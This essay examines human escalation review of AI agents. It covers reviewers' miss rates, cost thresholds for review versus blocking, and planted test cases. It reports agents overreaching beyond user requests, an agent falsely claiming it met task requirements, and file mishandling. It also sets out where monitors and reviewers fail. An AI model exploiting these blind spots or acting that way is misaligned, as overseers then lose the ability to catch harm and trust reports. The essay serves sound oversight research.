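Escalation sends the cases a monitor is unsure about to a person, who can also be wrong. If reviewers stop most of the harm that reaches them, escalation prevents some of the harm that automatic controls miss, but if they approve nearly everything, the same errors go through with an employee's approval. Researchers studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several groups measured how people review an agent's work.

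### Watching machines and overruling them

Writing about process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate tasks because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever nobody could automate, including checking the automation. She cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Her remedy was an automatic alarm, which is roughly what escalation provides. But somebody also has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

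Companies often automate decisions because a computer can make them faster and take more information into account, so an operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. In manually run plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this, but an employee who opens an alert about an agent's work may start without knowing anything about what the agent was doing. Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's experiments, so her paper gives no rate at which reviewers miss errors.

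*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Drawing partly on Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, he describes omission errors, in which people fail to act because an automated system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it.

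In one of Green's examples, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions disagreed with risk-assessment software, often to detain people it recommended releasing. A reviewer who often rejects the software's recommendations is therefore not necessarily a good reviewer. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistakes.

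Green also argues that these policies make agencies feel safe about using faulty software and shift the blame to low-level staff. He would require an agency to present evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Most of his evidence concerns predictions about people, which may take years to prove right or wrong. An employee who reviews an agent's payment can sometimes check it with a phone call, so reviewers of agents might do better.

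### What people approve when an agent asks

The measurements so far are not encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

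Anthropic's counts also indicate how much a person would add to the reviewing model. Of the 116 dangerous commands the model let through, the testers refused six. If the testers and the model had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

The testers in this study had to approve or reject every command, so they saw many routine prompts that escalation would mostly spare them. They were also not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the product that did better. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic conceded that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

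Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing escalation. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant to decide. A third group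 wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the person was asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

In the second design, the monitor flagged every instance of overreach, but people approved nearly half of them. Participants saw few prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each. In the third design, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they mostly said yes when asked.

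Yan counted an action as overreach if the user had not requested it, whether or not it did harm. Most participants approved a phone call to the airport, and many real users might welcome one. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates in the first two designs to 32% and 40%. The day was also simulated, so no one could lose money.

### Finding a fault in finished work

An agent may ask a reviewer to judge finished work instead of a single action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Although the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

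Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. A firm therefore can't find its reviewers' mistakes by asking them how sure they are. Skill seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other six.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that more time leads to better reviews. But it suggests that a careful review may take longer than most approval systems allow.

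### The cost rule when reviewers make mistakes

With the costs used earlier (10,000 euros for a missed harm, 50 for a wrong block and 5 for a review), every action with a probability of harm between 0.05% and 90% should go to a human reviewer, if that reviewer never makes mistakes.

Now suppose reviewers approve 30% of the harmful actions they see. If *p* is the probability of harm, a review costs 5 + 3,000*p* euros on average, because 30% of 10,000 is 3,000. Allowing the action still costs 10,000*p*, so review is cheaper than allowing when *p* is above 5/7,000, or about 0.07%. Blocking still costs 50(1 − *p*), so review is cheaper than blocking only when *p* is below 45/3,050, or about 1.5%.

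If reviewers miss a share *q* of harmful cases, review has the lowest expected loss when the probability that a case is harmful is between *r*/(*m*(1 − *q*)) and (*b* − *r*)/(*b* + *mq*). Here *m*, *b* and *r* are the losses from a miss, a wrong block and a review.

| Harmful cases the reviewer misses | Review is cheapest between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% and 90% |
| 10% | 0.06% and 4.3% |
| 30% | 0.07% and 1.5% |
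| 60% | 0.13% and 0.74% |
| 86.4%, as in Anthropic's test | 0.37% and 0.52% |
| 90% | Never |

The lower limit changes little at first, but the upper limit falls sharply. Blocking an action that has a 5% chance of being harmful costs 47.50 euros, while reviewing it costs 155 euros. The firm should therefore block its most suspicious cases outright and have people review those that are only slightly suspicious.

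Whether review is cheaper than blocking depends heavily on the cost of a wrong block. If wrongly blocking an urgent recall notice would cost 5,000 euros, review is cheaper up to about a 62% probability that sending the notice is harmful, even if reviewers miss 30% of harmful cases.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never block harmless work. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action refused about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, wrong refusals would add about 3 euros to each review, and the range would narrow slightly, from 0.07%–1.5% to 0.11%–1.4%. The fixed miss rate is a more serious simplification, since the testers in Anthropic's study did worse as the session went on.

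### Eight thousand hours of alerts

In the earlier base-rate example, ten million runs produced about 100,000 alerts, of which only 99 were true. At five minutes each, reading them all takes about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for five people. If reviewers recognise 70% of the 99 harmful runs, they stop about 69, which works out to 120 hours of reading per run stopped.

The reviews could still be worthwhile, since at 5 euros each they cost about 500,000 euros and prevent 690,000 euros of losses. But the reviewers must catch about 51% of the harmful runs for the firm to break even. The programmers in the study of silent defects caught 39%, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%.

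A reviewer who works through 96 alerts a day would see a harmful run about once every ten working days. The queue then becomes the kind of display Bainbridge warned about, where very little happens. A more thorough review, at 10.8 minutes per alert, would raise the total to 18,000 hours.

Companies avoid most of this cost by having people review very little. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. In one of its estimates, people read roughly 50 out of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

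### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Defenders of escalation can reply that the firm should not send reviewers all 100,000 alerts. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring alerts contain 80 of the 99 harmful runs. Reading those 10,000 alerts takes about 830 hours. If the shorter queue lets reviewers catch 90% of the harmful runs in it, they stop 72, slightly more than they would by reading everything. If they still catch only 70%, they stop 56.

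The reply therefore depends on whether people review better when they have less to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, so that every needless escalation uses up attention that a dangerous action might need, but it does not study actual reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions also fits the idea. Yan's results do not, because people who received ten prompts were no stricter than those who received 18. However, both groups may have received too few prompts for fatigue to set in.

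People may also review better when they judge a whole plan rather than a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual commands. Users probably make some of those rejections because of taste rather than danger.

Shortening the queue automatically can hide real attacks from reviewers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested an automatic system that sorts security alerts and dismisses those it considers harmless. On 1,247 alerts, it dismissed seven real attacks, which no analyst would then have seen. Any claim that a system has reduced reviewers' workload should therefore include the system's miss rate.

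### Summaries from an assisting model

A second model could summarise each case so that the reviewer doesn't have to read a long log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. Their new interface listed the task's requirements and marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted.

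Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the interface and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This was partly because the interface relied on the agent's own account and showed a green tick even when the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement.

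An assisting model can pass on the monitor's mistakes in the same way. Given the forged haulier's invoice, it might report that the amount matches the delivery and falls below the limit. Both statements are true, but they would make a clerk less likely to phone the haulier.

Using several different models helps somewhat. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The forged invoice is similar because it lacks the haulier's real account number. Pooling the systems' findings might also swamp a reviewer with false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

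The firm could instead have its software retrieve evidence, such as the account number from the haulier's earlier invoices, without giving a verdict. The clerk would then see the mismatch even if every model had missed it.

### Planted checks on reviewers

The firm can measure its reviewers by mixing staged harmful cases into their queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Planting flaws only among the alerts would show how well reviewers judge what they receive, but not what the monitor misses.

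A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 21 of 30, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 85%. With a range that wide, the firm can barely judge whether reviewing its 100,000 alerts is worthwhile.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to achieve this, because operators would stop trusting it. The firm can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and identifying each test after they have decided it. The effect on alertness may still be brief. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. Participants fixed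 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice may explain part of that improvement.

### Information, time and authority to refuse

Many reviewers fail because the prompt doesn't show what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

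*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common type of prompt, a single command awaiting approval, is among the least informative. For the office agent, "Send email to haulier with attachment" is a poor prompt. A better one would include the workbook's name, a list of its sheets, a note that one sheet contains customers' phone numbers, and a warning that nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

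A reviewer also needs the power to say no. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. Amer and colleagues write that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight, and that the people accountable need the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes or stop using a system.

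The firm can test whether reviewers have the authority to refuse by looking at what happens after a refusal. If clerks have to justify delaying a manager's payment but can blame the software when they approve a forged invoice, they will learn to approve. The firm could record how often managers reverse refusals and whether any reviewer has ever stopped expensive work.

### A trial of what reviewers add

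Most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A better trial would have professional reviewers judge their firm's real alerts during several weeks of ordinary work. Staff outside the review team would plant harmful cases whose actions could not take effect.

Before sending a case to a person, the monitor would record whether it would have allowed or blocked the action on its own. The firm could then count the harmful actions that people stopped but the monitor would have allowed, and those that people approved but the monitor would have blocked. In Anthropic's test, there were six of the first kind and 800 of the second. The firm would also count the harmless actions that people wrongly refused and those that they approved but the monitor would have blocked, then apply its cost rule to all four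 counts.

Reviewers should be randomly assigned to get the raw record, a summary, or independent evidence such as earlier account numbers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a useful model for this. It assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces and collected 960 decisions. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around the actions' combined consequences, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation.

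Each group would need about 93 planted cases to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards, and more if each reviewer handles many of them. At one planted case per 1,000 alerts, that means 93,000 alerts and about 7,750 hours of reading per group. At one per 100, the reading takes about 775 hours, but reviewers who see harm ten times as often may be more alert. The firm could run groups at one in 100 and one in 20 to see whether the catch rate falls as harm becomes rarer. If it does, the rate at one in 1,000 is probably lower still, and the firm should be cautious about assuming that its reviewers reach the 51% they need.
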